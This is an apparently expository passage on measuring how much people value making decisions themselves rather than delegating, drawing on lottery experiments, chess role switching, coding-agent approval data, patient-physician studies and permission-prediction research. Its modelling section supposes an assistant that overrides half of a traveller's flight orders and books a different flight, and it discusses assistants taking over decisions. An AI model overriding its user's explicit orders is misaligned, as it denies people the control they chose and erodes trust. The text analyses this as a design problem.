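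The options were lotteries, because a researcher can adjust their value in small steps. The first was the same for everyone and paid 1,600 points 75 per cent of the time and 600 points otherwise, averaging 1,350. The second paid either 600 points or a larger prize, with equal chances. With a prize of 2,100 it also averaged 1,350, but it was riskier, so a cautious person would need a bigger prize to like it as much as the first.

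To find the right prize for each person, a computer program offered her ten choices between the two lotteries and varied the prize between 1,890 and 2,840 points. If she took the first lottery when the prize was 2,300 and the second when it was 2,400, the program would then try a prize in between. It selected most of the prizes to give as much information as possible about the prize at which she switched and how consistently she answered. For a perfectly consistent participant, it could locate the switch to within 10 points, which were worth less than a penny.

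The second step measured how much the participant would pay to choose for herself. She saw the two lotteries that she liked equally and decided ten times between "I choose", at a stated price, and "I delegate", which was free. Prices went up to 600 points and could also be negative, which meant she received a bonus for choosing. If she delegated, another participant, who earned a fixed amount whatever happened, chose for her. Since B was zero, the price at which she switched from choosing to delegating was her K. Someone who delegated even when offered a 50-point bonus for choosing had a K below −50.

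The same procedure would work for flights. If the traveller is indifferent between the 6:10 at £120 and the 11:00 at £150, the flights themselves give her no reason to care who picks. If she still refuses a £3 discount for letting the assistant pick, her K for that decision is at least £3.

Among the 1,422 people in the main online sample, the average K was 67 points, or 5 per cent of the lottery's expected value. Of these people, 53.8 per cent would pay to choose, giving up 184 points on average (14 per cent of the expected value). K was zero for 19.1 per cent, meaning they refused to pay anything but accepted any bonus. The remaining 27.1 per cent would pay an average of 119 points (9 per cent) to avoid choosing. The median K was only 12 points, so people who would pay a great deal to choose raise the overall average considerably.

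| Who chooses if the participant delegates | People | K above zero | K zero | K below zero | Average K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant, online | 1,422 | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% | 67 |
| Another participant, in the laboratory | about 120 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 43 |
| A coin toss, online | 195 | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% | 33 |

Sixty-seven points in the online experiment were worth less than 7 pence, and people may give up small sums more readily than large ones. Freundt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with students in a laboratory at the University of Fribourg, where each point was worth much more. The average K was lower, at 43 points, and the median was zero, but the differences from the online sample were small enough to be due to chance.

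The method depends on finding two options that the person likes equally. If she actually prefers one, choosing lets her take it, and this benefit, B, gets counted as part of K. The researchers excluded 370 of 1,792 participants because their choices gave no usable switching point, for example because they picked the same lottery every time. About half of the remaining participants answered very consistently. For this half, any remaining B was worth less than 1 per cent of the lottery's value, compared with an average K of 5.6 per cent. B could have inflated the result substantially only for the 4.3 per cent with the most erratic answers.

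Participants' later choices also provided a more direct check. Of the 743 who kept the choice and went on to make it, 49.3 per cent took the first lottery. This nearly even split does not prove much, because it would also appear if half the participants strongly preferred each lottery. But if the program had set some prizes too high, people with higher prizes should have favoured the second lottery, and they did not.

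### When a coin decides

Freundt and colleagues also ran a version in which delegating meant leaving the choice to a coin toss. The average K fell from 67 points to 33. Among the 97 people with the most consistent answers, it was 15 points, which could be chance, though a modest positive value would be easy to miss in so small a group.

The drop suggests that people pay partly to stop another person from deciding for them. That fits the dislike of interference that Neri and Rommeswinkel found, because a coin has no preferences to impose. But the researchers recruited the coin group more than a year after the others and left Americans out of it, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

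It is hard to say whether people would treat an AI assistant more like the coin or more like another person. It may have no wishes of its own about the flight, as the coin has none, but it considers the options and forms a view of which one she should have, as a person would. The shape experiment shows that people can be very reluctant to delegate to software, but its premiums can't be compared with these because B was not zero there. An obvious next experiment would again find, for each participant, two lotteries she values equally, but vary whether the delegate is a person, a coin or an assistant that has studied her earlier choices.

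### People who would rather not choose

If K is really negative for the 27.1 per cent, designers would be wrong to assume that users always welcome being deferred to. An assistant that brings every decision back to these people would make them worse off by giving them control they don't want.

Freundt and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the participants' choices. To a participant, a stranger picking between two equally good lotteries is much like a random draw. In earlier experiments, some people paid to let chance decide between lotteries, which economists have explained as a taste for randomness. A participant with that taste would pay to delegate, whatever she thought about making decisions, while one who dislikes added randomness would pay to choose, and the researchers would record a positive K.

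The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it offers some clues. Delegating to a coin is at least as random as delegating to a stranger, but people paid less to avoid it, so randomness can't fully explain a positive K. A taste for randomness looks more plausible as an explanation for a negative K. People who like to mix between similar options should give slightly inconsistent answers near their switching point, and 34 per cent of participants with moderately consistent answers would pay to delegate, compared with 22 per cent of the most consistent.

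The explanations have different consequences for an assistant. A user who dislikes randomness should be satisfied once she can predict what the assistant will book, but one who values choosing will still want to choose for herself.

The share of people who avoid choosing also depends on what they get instead. In an experiment with 3,984 people in Germany, Grüner and Rohde (2022), in *The Value of Choice*, found that the average value of an additional choice was negative. They estimated that about 41 per cent of people had a positive value. Some participants chose directly from a list of lotteries, usually three. Others saw the same lotteries with one set apart, and could accept that one or ask to choose among the rest. If people cared only about the lotteries, the one set apart should have been equally popular in both groups. But 38 per cent took it when it was set apart, compared with 24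 per cent when it was listed first among the others.

Careless answers could explain some of this. Someone who clicks at random takes the first of three lotteries a third of the time when choosing from the full list, but half the time when it is offered alone. Grüner and Rohde dropped the fastest quarter of participants and found almost the same gap (23 against 36 per cent), so haste is an unlikely explanation, though slow participants can be careless too.

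Even if the result is correct, it does not contradict the positive average in the other experiments. The participants could see the lottery set apart before they accepted it, so they avoided a comparison but still made the decision themselves. Similarly, a traveller might be pleased when her assistant suggests the 11:00 flight and asks her to confirm, but annoyed when it books the flight without asking. Her K for making the decision could be positive even though she dislikes going through lists of flights.

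### Prices and questionnaire scores

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) tested whether, as one would expect, people who say they want more control on Burger and Cooper's questionnaire also give up more for it. They gave 791 of their online participants this questionnaire and four other measures of control and autonomy. Their *Online Appendix* reports correlations with K of 0.057 for desire for control, 0.062 for a survey question about perceived freedom and control, 0.05 for self-efficacy, 0.03 for locus of control and 0.008 for a scale of autonomous functioning.

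With a correlation of 0.057, knowing a person's desire-for-control score would narrow a designer's uncertainty about that person's K by less than 0.2 per cent. Chance alone could produce a correlation of that size. Given the sample size, the true correlation for this task probably lies between about −0.01 and 0.13.

Freundt and colleagues conclude that the price is unrelated to scores on the scales, which is slightly too strong for the desire for control scale. An analysis in the appendix that uses the median K instead of the average found that people would pay 23 points more for each additional point on that scale, with a standard error of 10. The figure fell to 11, with a standard error of 9, once the researchers took account of characteristics such as age, gender and willingness to take risks. There may be a link, but it is far too weak to help infer how much an individual user wants control.

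To explain why people who say they want control don't pay for it, Freundt and colleagues argue that the scales instead measure how much freedom, control or ability people believe they have. This explanation works well for locus of control and self-efficacy, which are beliefs, but less well for the desire for control scale, which is mostly about what people want. However, that scale also covers leading others, avoiding orders and being well informed, none of which matters when a stranger picks one of two lotteries, so only part of the score could be relevant to the price people put on control.

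Noise might also explain this result. The researchers measured each person's K only once, so nobody knows how well it would agree with a second measurement, and they cite research suggesting that what people say about themselves often correlates weakly with what they do when money is involved. But noise would have to be extreme to explain the result on its own. Suppose the true correlation were 0.3 and the questionnaire had its usual reliability of 0.80. Even if half of the variation in K were noise, the correlation in the data would be about 0.19, well above the likely range. To bring it down to 0.13, noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation. The people in the sample were more consistent than that suggests, since about six in ten answered the pricing questions with the highest consistency the program could record.

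Freundt and Herz provide further evidence against noise as the main cause. Using a similar method in nine countries, they found that people who valued self-reliance and personal identity more had a stronger preference for choosing. So some survey answers predict, at least a little, how much people will give up for control.

The most likely reason is that the task was too narrow to reveal a general wish for control. The researchers removed the benefit of choosing by making the options equally good, but this also removed most of the reasons people care about a choice. Someone may feel strongly about deciding where she lives and still not care which of two equivalent gambles a stranger picks for her. Freundt and colleagues accept that K may depend heavily on context. Their measure also seems to reflect something specific to gambling, since people who described themselves as more willing to take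 risks would pay more to choose.

Researchers could test these explanations by measuring each person's K twice for several kinds of decision. If a person's K for lotteries changed a lot between the two measurements, noise would be the main problem. If it stayed the same but was only weakly related to her K for flights or medical appointments, the task would be too narrow. If her K was similar across all of them but unrelated to her questionnaire score, the questionnaire would be measuring something else.

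Until someone does this, a designer who has both a score and a price should give more weight to the price, but only for decisions like the one that produced it. Getting a price is also laborious, since Freundt and colleagues needed twenty decisions from each person to measure one K. A real user who noticed that refusing small discounts brought larger ones would also have a good reason to keep refusing. An assistant will see far more of her ordinary behaviour than of such decisions, and in ordinary behaviour no one has set a price and B is rarely zero.

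## Reading the wish for control from orders, approvals and interruptions

Most of what an assistant observes is orders. Milli and colleagues proposed learning a person's preferences from her orders, but under the usual assumptions those orders contain no information about K, how much she wants to decide for herself.

### Why K drops out of orders

The following derivation is this reference's own. It adds K to the model of Milli and colleagues, in which the person is noisily rational and β measures her noise. She gets K whenever the assistant carries out her order, because only then has she decided the matter. If she expects it to carry out every order, then ordering flight a is worth R(a) + K to her, and she orders it with probability

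P(a) = exp((R(a) + K)/β) / Σ exp((R(b) + K)/β)

where the sum runs over all the flights b that she could order. The factor exp(K/β) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels:

P(a) = exp(R(a)/β) / Σ exp(R(b)/β)

If β is 1 and three flights are worth 3, 2 and 1 to her, she orders them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time, whether K is 0, 5 or −5. A thousand orders might reveal precisely how she weighs price against departure hour, but they would give the assistant no information about K.

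K no longer cancels out if she expects the assistant to follow some orders more readily than others. Suppose the 11:00 is worth zero to her and the 6:10 is worth one, but the assistant overrides half of her orders for early flights and books the 11:00. Ordering the 11:00 is then worth K, while ordering the 6:10 is worth 0.5 + 0.5K. If K is zero, she orders the 6:10 about 62 per cent of the time. If K is 3, she orders it 27 per cent of the time, because she would rather have the assistant follow an order for a worse flight than risk an override.

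Her orders now depend on K, but they mislead an assistant that ignores K. Such an assistant sees few orders for early flights, becomes more confident that she prefers late ones, and has more reason to override the next early order. The more she minds being overridden, the more her orders will seem to confirm the assistant's estimate.

### Behaviour that can reveal K

K affects a person's behaviour when she compares deciding with not deciding. She makes this comparison when she says "book me something" instead of naming a flight, or when she changes a setting so that the assistant asks before it books. She may also make it after an override, when she can accept the assistant's flight or go to the trouble of switching back to the one she chose.

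If reversing an override costs her c in time and fees, she gains from it when

R(her flight) − R(assistant's flight) + K > c

A traveller who agrees that the 11:00 flight is one unit better, and still spends two units of effort to get the 6:10 back, must have a K above 3. But the assistant rarely knows what she thinks of the two flights. It overrode her because it estimated that the 11:00 was better, and her reversing the booking may mean that this estimate was wrong. For example, a traveller with a funeral at noon would rebook the 6:10 even if her K were zero.

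Her words may be better evidence than the reversal itself. "I have to be there by noon" is about the flight, while "I asked for the 6:10" suggests that she minds being overridden. If she does nothing, the assistant learns little, since she may have been satisfied, put off by the cancellation fee, or unaware that anything had changed. A setting she has never changed is also weak evidence, because it may reflect the designer's choice more than hers.

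### Two travellers who behave alike

Delegation choices look more promising but, like the prices that people pay to keep a decision, they depend only on B + K. A noisily rational person keeps a decision with probability

P(keep) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(B + K)/β))

Two hypothetical travellers, Ann and Beth, each keep 80 per cent of their booking decisions and delegate the rest. If β is 1, B + K must be 1.39 for both. Ann rightly thinks the assistant's flight choices are better than hers by one unit on average, but she likes to decide. Beth doesn't value deciding for its own sake, but she wrongly believes she picks better flights than the assistant.

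| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| B, as she sees it | −1 | 1.39 |
| K | 2.39 | 0 |
| Share of decisions she keeps | 80% | 80% |
| B, once she has seen the assistant's record | −1 | −1 |
| Share she then keeps | 80% | 27% |

Even after watching each of them make a thousand decisions, the assistant could place B + K between about 1.23 and 1.54 but could not tell how much of the sum is B and how much is K. What it should do depends on that split. If it took over all the bookings, Ann would get flights worth one unit more but lose a say worth 2.39, leaving her 1.39 worse off per decision. Beth would be one unit better off per decision, although she expects to be 1.39 worse off.

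Going by the last two rows of the table, an assistant could distinguish the two travellers by showing both of them its record and watching who changes her behaviour. The method of Freundt and colleagues requires two flights that a traveller likes equally, which an assistant will rarely come across. After the travellers have seen the record, ten more decisions would be enough to tell them apart fairly reliably. If the designer concludes that anyone who keeps six or more of the ten is like Ann, the chance of misclassifying either woman is about 3 per cent.

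This works only if both of them believe the record. Suppose Beth suspects that the assistant has shown only its best months, so her B falls only to 0.5. She would then keep 62 per cent of her decisions. An assistant that assumed she was fully convinced would take her B to be −1 and infer a K of 1.5, mistaking her doubts for a wish to decide. Her doubts may also be justified. She may be the better judge if the record scores flights only on price and punctuality, and she chooses hers so that her brother can meet her.

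### Any behaviour fits any preferences

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a general problem, of which Ann and Beth are a mild case. The paper divides a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases, false beliefs and slips. K belongs to the reward function, and Beth's mistaken opinion of her own skill belongs to the planner. An observer sees only the behaviour that the reward function and planner produce together.

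Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner gets from the reward function to the behaviour. The proof takes one line, since a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. Ann's bookings are therefore compatible with her wanting nothing. They are also compatible with a reward function that gives her one point for whatever she does, which would make her perfectly rational. If the reward function instead takes a point away for whatever she does, and her planner always seeks the lowest score, everything she does is a mistake.

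Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an assistant can't rule out such contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying a planner to a reward function yields the behaviour, and that step adds very little to the program, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The absurd explanations take very little code to construct from the behaviour, so they are close to the minimum length. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases contains more information than her behaviour, so it needs a longer program. Reversing every preference and having the planner reverse them back also adds almost nothing to the length.

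These conclusions depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, so they limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, and what counts as reasonable is an open problem. But more observation would not help the assistant, because they already assume it can predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

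They also discuss a more familiar ambiguity, that adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which behaviour is best. They say this isn't a problem because the person still ranks the options the same way. K is such a constant for orders that the assistant always follows. But K becomes a problem once the assistant considers overriding her, because it applies only when she decides.

An assistant needs, on their account, normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's preferences or planning that no observation could establish. The example of Ann and Beth already relies on some, including that both are noisily rational and that β is 1. If β were 2, keeping 80 per cent of decisions would imply a B + K of 2.77. The test with the record also depends on people believing good evidence when they see it.

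The theorem still applies if the designer asks Beth why she keeps booking her own flights, because her answer is behaviour too. The designer has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own reasons. Those assumptions still seem safer than most of the ones needed to infer K from her bookings. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about whether someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions a designer could try to write down.

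### Chess players who change roles

Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, tried to detect from behaviour when someone wants to change how she shares work with a machine. They used a form of chess in which two partners make each move together. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" picks a move with a piece of that type. Before every move, the human player chose which role to take, and a chess program took the other.

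The 21 players came from a local chess club and ranged from novices to strong club players. Their partner was Maia, a program trained to imitate human play, including mistakes, at the level of an intermediate club player. The researchers did not tell the players how strong it was. After practising on four set positions, each player completed one full game while a webcam tracked their gaze, then explained their choices in an interview. In total, they made 1,167 moves and changed roles on 405 of them.

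Nargund and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, each second while a player was thinking, whether the player would switch roles. They tested it only on players whose data was not used in training. The table gives two measures of its accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random moment before a switch higher than a random moment before the player keeps the same role. PR-AUC summarises what fraction of the predicted switches are correct as the score required to predict a switch varies.

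| Information given to the classifier | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Board position only | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Gaze, timing, and game and role history | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Gaze and timing only | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Using all the available information, the classifier caught 56 per cent of the moments before a switch, and half of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply an overall accuracy of about 61 per cent. Always predicting that nobody would switch would have been equally accurate, but would have caught no switches.

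The paper puts more weight on the gaze data than these results justify. Players' eyes wandered more before a switch, and the difference is too reliable to be chance, but it is small: about a sixth of a standard deviation on one measure and a little over a fifth on another. With only gaze and timing, the classifier was barely better than chance for new players. Most of its predictive power came from adding the state of the board, which describes the player's situation, not how much that player liked to decide.

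A switch is also poor evidence about K, even if a classifier could predict it perfectly. Both roles involve deciding one thing and delegating another, although many players felt that the brain had more control. In the interviews, players gave very different reasons for their choices. After the program lost a knight, one took the brain role more and more to limit the damage it could do, which is a judgement about B. Several became the hand when they were short of time or had too many options and wanted the program to narrow them down. Another took the hand role to test whether the program would notice a piece in danger, so his choice is little evidence of which role he preferred.

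A new user might behave the same way, letting an assistant book a few unimportant trips to find out how good it is. If the assistant counted those trips as evidence that she had little wish for control, it would take over more while she was still making up her mind.

The players' switches also did not show that they knew which division of labour worked best. Moves after a switch lost 0.79 pawns on average, compared with 0.60 for other moves. Players may have switched when the position was already difficult, though the researchers' measure of how critical the position was did not differ reliably before switches. The researchers suggest that people often misjudge which partner should do what, and some players said that thinking about it was extra work.

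### What rising approval means

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, offers evidence on a much larger scale. By default, it asks the user to approve each action. The user can switch to full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, and can interrupt it at any time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of their sessions. By 750 sessions the figure is above 40 per cent. More experienced people also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions.

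Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, watching for trouble instead of approving every step. That is plausible, and the rise in interruptions is evidence against the idea that users simply stop paying attention. But someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse the action when the agent asks. Some extra interruptions should therefore appear whenever people turn the approval prompts off, even if they want the same amount of control as before. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

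A user will keep the prompts on if B + K exceeds the burden on her attention. Auto-approval can therefore rise for several reasons, and a designer would need different checks to tell them apart.

| Possible reason | What changes for the user | What a designer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | B falls | Does she go back to approving actions after a serious mistake? |
| Fatigue | Prompts become a greater burden | Does she turn them on again if the agent asks less often? |
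| Default settings and habit | Perhaps nothing | Do new users differ if auto-approval is the default? |
| A weak wish for control | Perhaps nothing, if K was always low | Does she still delegate when checking is quick and she knows the task better? |

Trust probably explains part of the rise. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. One would expect this if B were falling, though these staff work for the company that makes the agent.

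Anthropic's data on other agents built on its models suggest that the burden of approving also affects how much people approve. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. A person can want more control over a big job than a small one and still approve less of it. People who leave the prompts on could also get tired and click "approve" without reading. They would then have little control over what the agent does, even though they would look like careful supervisors in the log.

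Default settings must account for some of the rise, as Anthropic acknowledges, because everyone starts with manual approval and can only move away from it. A K that was low all along can explain the rise only in combination with this default. For instance, users who never wanted to approve anything may have needed time to find the setting.

The increase may also reflect who keeps using the product. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have liked delegating from the beginning. An analyst would need to follow the same people over time to rule this out. The averages also don't show whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt more.

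The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. Anthropic used Claude, its language model, to sort 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause. In 32 per cent, the largest category, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users wanted to take the next step themselves in only 7 per cent, and these interruptions look most like an expression of K. But a user may want to run a test or release the software herself because she does not trust the agent with it, which would again reflect B. The categories are also Claude's guesses from session records, and nobody asked the users for their reasons.

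People who interrupt an agent less often may still want just as much control. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it asked more often than people interrupted. An agent that asks at the right moments gives its user less reason to step in, so the interruption rate depends partly on when the agent asks. Programming is also unusually easy to supervise because people can test code before they use it, whereas a traveller who lets her assistant buy non-refundable tickets cannot check them in the same way.

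### How well physicians guess

Physicians face a similar task when they judge how much say a patient wants in her treatment. Researchers often measure this wish with the Control Preferences Scale, a set of five cards that each describe a role. *Predicting the preferences for involvement in medical decision making among patients* describes a version in which the roles range from making decisions alone, through deciding together with the doctor, to having the doctor decide. The patient ranks the cards, and a researcher can ask the physician which role he thinks she prefers.

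*Patient preferences versus physician perceptions of treatment decisions in cancer care* (Bruera, 2001) compared the role 78 patients wanted in treatment decisions with the role their physicians thought they wanted, after each patient's first assessment at a palliative care clinic. Physicians picked the right one of five options for 30 patients, or 38 per cent. When the options were merged into active, shared and passive roles, physicians were right for 35, or 45 per cent. Guessing at random, but choosing each role as often as the physicians did, would have been right about 36 per cent of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14, and its confidence interval just included zero.

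The physicians were right 45 per cent of the time, and would have done much better by assuming that every patient wanted a shared role, as 63 per cent of patients in that clinic did. They predicted a shared role for only 39 per cent and overestimated how many patients wanted each of the other two roles. An assistant that knows what similar users permit also has a base rate, and its reading of an individual's behaviour should be more accurate than that base rate before anyone relies on it.

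The right assumption differs between groups, however. In *Desire for information and involvement in treatment decisions*, Elkin, Kim and colleagues (2007) interviewed 73 people aged 70 to 89 with advanced bowel cancer and asked their 19 oncologists what each patient wanted. Fifty-two per cent of the patients preferred a passive role. The oncologists' perceptions matched the patients' preferences for control in 41 per cent of cases.

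Physicians may also err in a consistent direction, but not always the same one. *A Survey Study of Patient-Physician Communication and Treatment Decision-Making Preference* covered people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Once the disease had stabilised, patients most often preferred to decide together with a physician (50.5 per cent) or to leave the final decision to a physician who considers their thoughts (28.6 per cent). Physicians also guessed most often that patients wanted to decide together (35.0 per cent), but their next most common guess was that patients wanted to make the final decision themselves after considering the physician's opinion (31.7 per cent). These physicians seem to have overestimated how much control patients wanted, although the survey compared groups and did not match each physician's guess to a particular patient.

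What patients do is an unreliable guide to how much control they want. When the same patients began treatment, they most often left every decision to a physician, although the largest group said they would have preferred to decide together. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that patients' reported role matched their preferred one in 60 per cent of cases on average, so inferring the preferred role from the reported one would be wrong about four times in ten.

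An assistant may have months of records for one person, whereas the physicians in Bruera's study had one assessment. The assistant can also learn from its errors if the user corrects it. But the physicians could talk to the patient and see her face. Both studies that compared physicians' guesses with patients' answers recommend finding out each patient's preference directly.

The answers need careful interpretation. In *Patients' Preferences for Participation in Treatment Decision-Making at the End of Life*, every patient wanted the physician to take part because of his knowledge and experience. A card picked for that reason reflects B as well as K, just as a delegation choice does. Almost all of the patients also found it hard to pick a single card and said they could imagine wanting a different role in another situation or for another kind of decision.

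## Carrying an estimate to another person, task or level of stakes

If patients want more say in some decisions than in others, an assistant can't assume that what it learned from one decision holds for the next. It still has to reuse estimates from other people and tasks, because it has no record of a new user, and even a long record covers only some tasks. For example, an assistant may have seen a traveller book a hundred flights before she first asks it to dispute a medical bill.

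### How much depends on the person and how much on the task

Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 drivers, nearly all of them in Germany, how much a car should do by itself. For each of 14 functions, such as adjusting the temperature or overtaking, the drivers chose one or more of five levels:

- 0: the driver acts without help
- 1: the driver acts, and the car makes suggestions
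- 2: the car acts if the driver approves
- 3: the car acts unless the driver vetoes it
- 4: the car acts by itself

The averages ran from 0.53 for starting a film to 2.77 for giving a weather update, and most were between 1 and 2.

Differences between functions accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in the answers, and differences between people for another 20 per cent. The other 60 per cent was a mixture of noise and individual preferences about particular functions. For example, a driver might generally like automation but want to pick her own music. Each driver answered only once per function, so the noise can't be separated from these preferences.

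Given these shares, a driver's answer about one function reveals little about her answer on another. Once an assistant allows for the average of each function, the two answers should correlate at about 20/(20 + 60), or 0.25. Suppose a driver wants the car to set the ambient lighting by itself and answers 4, which is 1.52 above the average for lighting. The best guess for her answer about starting a film is then the average for that function, 0.53, plus a quarter of 1.52, which is 0.91. Her first answer moves the guess slightly and narrows the uncertainty by about 6 per cent. Even if the assistant knew her general attitude to automation perfectly, three-quarters of the variation between drivers on any one function would remain unexplained.

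*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, and covered a much wider range of tasks. Each participant was given nine tasks, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). Travel had the highest average rating and mental health the lowest.

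| Area | Average answer | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

People disagreed widely within each area. The nine areas account for only about 4 per cent of the variation, a figure calculated from the published averages and the overall spread of answers. The rest comes from differences between people, differences between tasks in the same area, combinations of the two, and noise, in unknown proportions. The share is smaller than the 20 per cent for car functions partly because each area groups five different tasks. Travel, for instance, includes both booking flights and writing a packing list. The fact that a request concerns money is therefore, on its own, very weak evidence of how much of the task the user wants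 to hand over.

Trust in the AI agent for the task was the best predictor of delegation. After allowing for the other factors, each additional point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.47 points more delegation. Having used AI for the same task before went with 0.16 points more, and each point of expected savings went with 0.07 points more. The measure closest to K was worry that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling, and each point of it went with only 0.08 points less delegation. Trust mostly affects B, so B may explain more of these answers than K does. However, participants answered the trust and delegation questions together, and about imaginary systems, which could make the link between trust and delegation look stronger than it is.

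Participants' income, politics and overall attitude to AI were not reliably related to how much they would delegate once the researchers accounted for each participant's views of the specific task.

A designer could instead try to predict preferences from the characteristics of a new task. Zepf and colleagues had their drivers rate each function on 12 characteristics, including safety risk, privacy and urgency, then trained models on 13 functions and tested them on the one left out. The models ranked the functions fairly well, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.73 between the predicted and actual averages. But they predicted an individual's answers barely better than a baseline that chose all five levels every time (0.39 to 0.40 against 0.375, where 1 is perfect). A designer could use such a model to decide that a car should start films less freely than it reports the weather, but not to decide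 what a particular driver wants.

### Whether higher stakes raise the wish to decide

Safety risk, social risk and increased safety were the most useful characteristics for predicting how much automation drivers wanted. Drivers wanted less where a function could cause danger or embarrassment, and more where it could make them safer. High stakes can therefore lead a person to keep a decision if she fears the assistant's mistakes, or to hand it over if she fears her own. More than half of the older cancer patients described earlier preferred a passive role, although few decisions have higher stakes than theirs. In the delegation survey, how much a task affected someone's long-term well-being or identity did not predict respondents' answers once the researchers had controlled for trust and the other factors.

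None of this shows what happens to K itself. Korting (2019) studied that question in *Taking a Load Off*, with household electricity in mind. Some electricity companies pay households for the right to switch off their air conditioners when demand is too high. Few households sign up. Korting cites a report on 32 such programmes in which participation averaged 9.4 per cent. Households that decline may distrust the company or dislike the heat, but they may also object to someone else controlling their appliances.

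Korting isolates that objection by comparing two contracts for a household that values an hour of cooling at $3. On one day in ten, the company switches off the air conditioner under the first contract and raises the price of that hour to $3.35 under the second. The household goes without cooling on that day under both contracts, so it has no reason to prefer the second unless it values making the decision.

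Korting tested the idea in a laboratory with 180 students who earned $1 for each word they found in a puzzle. They had 30 seconds, but could sometimes buy 30 more. Suppose the extra time is worth $3 to a student. She faces a lottery with an 80 per cent chance that she may buy it for $1.25 and a 20 per cent chance that she may not buy it at all. If she is neutral about risk and doesn't care about control, she would accept a fixed price of up to

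0.8 × $1.25 + 0.2 × $3 = $1.60

to avoid the lottery. If she accepts $1.90, the additional 30 cents is her premium for control, about 19 per cent.

The average premium was between 9 and 32 per cent, and 76 per cent of the students had a positive premium. Korting then doubled either the payment per word or the chance of losing the option. Each time, the dollar premium rose almost in proportion, so the percentage stayed roughly the same.

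That is some evidence that K grows with the stakes, but the test was narrow. Korting excluded 137 people for reasons such as inconsistent answers or inattention. The students' explanations suggest that they overestimated how useful the option would be, so part of the premium may be B. They also lost the option to chance rather than to a person or machine that decided for them. The test doubled a payment of $1, so it is weak evidence about decisions worth a thousand times more.

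An assistant that learns from low-stakes decisions needs to know how K changes with the stakes. Consider Ann, the hypothetical traveller who expects the assistant's flights to be one unit better than hers but values deciding for herself at K = 2.39. She keeps 80 per cent of her bookings. If the stakes triple, her B falls from −1 to −3, but her record of low-stakes bookings can't show whether K triples too. If it does, she will keep 98 per cent of the more important bookings, but if K stays at 2.39, she will keep only 35 per cent.

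### Predicting from similar users

An assistant that lacks evidence about one user can look for others who have behaved like her. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this for decisions about personal data. They showed 205 people short invented scenarios in which an AI agent asked to share data with a tool to complete a task. For each item, participants could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no for this occasion and be asked again next time.

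Answers depended on the type of task. Participants chose "always share" for 56 per cent of requests about entertainment but 22 per cent of those about finance. Answers also varied within each type. For travel, the figure was 44 per cent when the tool was a calendar and 18 per cent when it was a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans in these scenarios.

The researchers used collaborative filtering, the method behind many film and shopping recommendations. It starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each request. Most cells are empty because nobody has answered everything. The method fills the gaps by finding people with similar answers. If two users both share their calendars and refuse to share passport scans, and one of them also refuses to share bank details, the other will probably refuse too. Wu and colleagues used a version that learns a list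 of numbers for every person and every request, adjusting each list towards those it is connected to. It combines a person's list with a request's list to produce a score, and a high score predicts permission.

They also had a language model predict the person's next decision from their profile and past decisions. Their combined model added the most confident collaborative filtering results to that information.

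| Method | Correct predictions | Refused requests that it would have granted |
|---|---|---|
| Similar users only | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Person's own decisions and profile | 84.4% | 17.9% |
| Combined | 85.1% | 15.2% |
| Combined, with decisions from only 1 to 4 scenarios | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| Combined, with none of the person's decisions | 66.9% | 30.6% |

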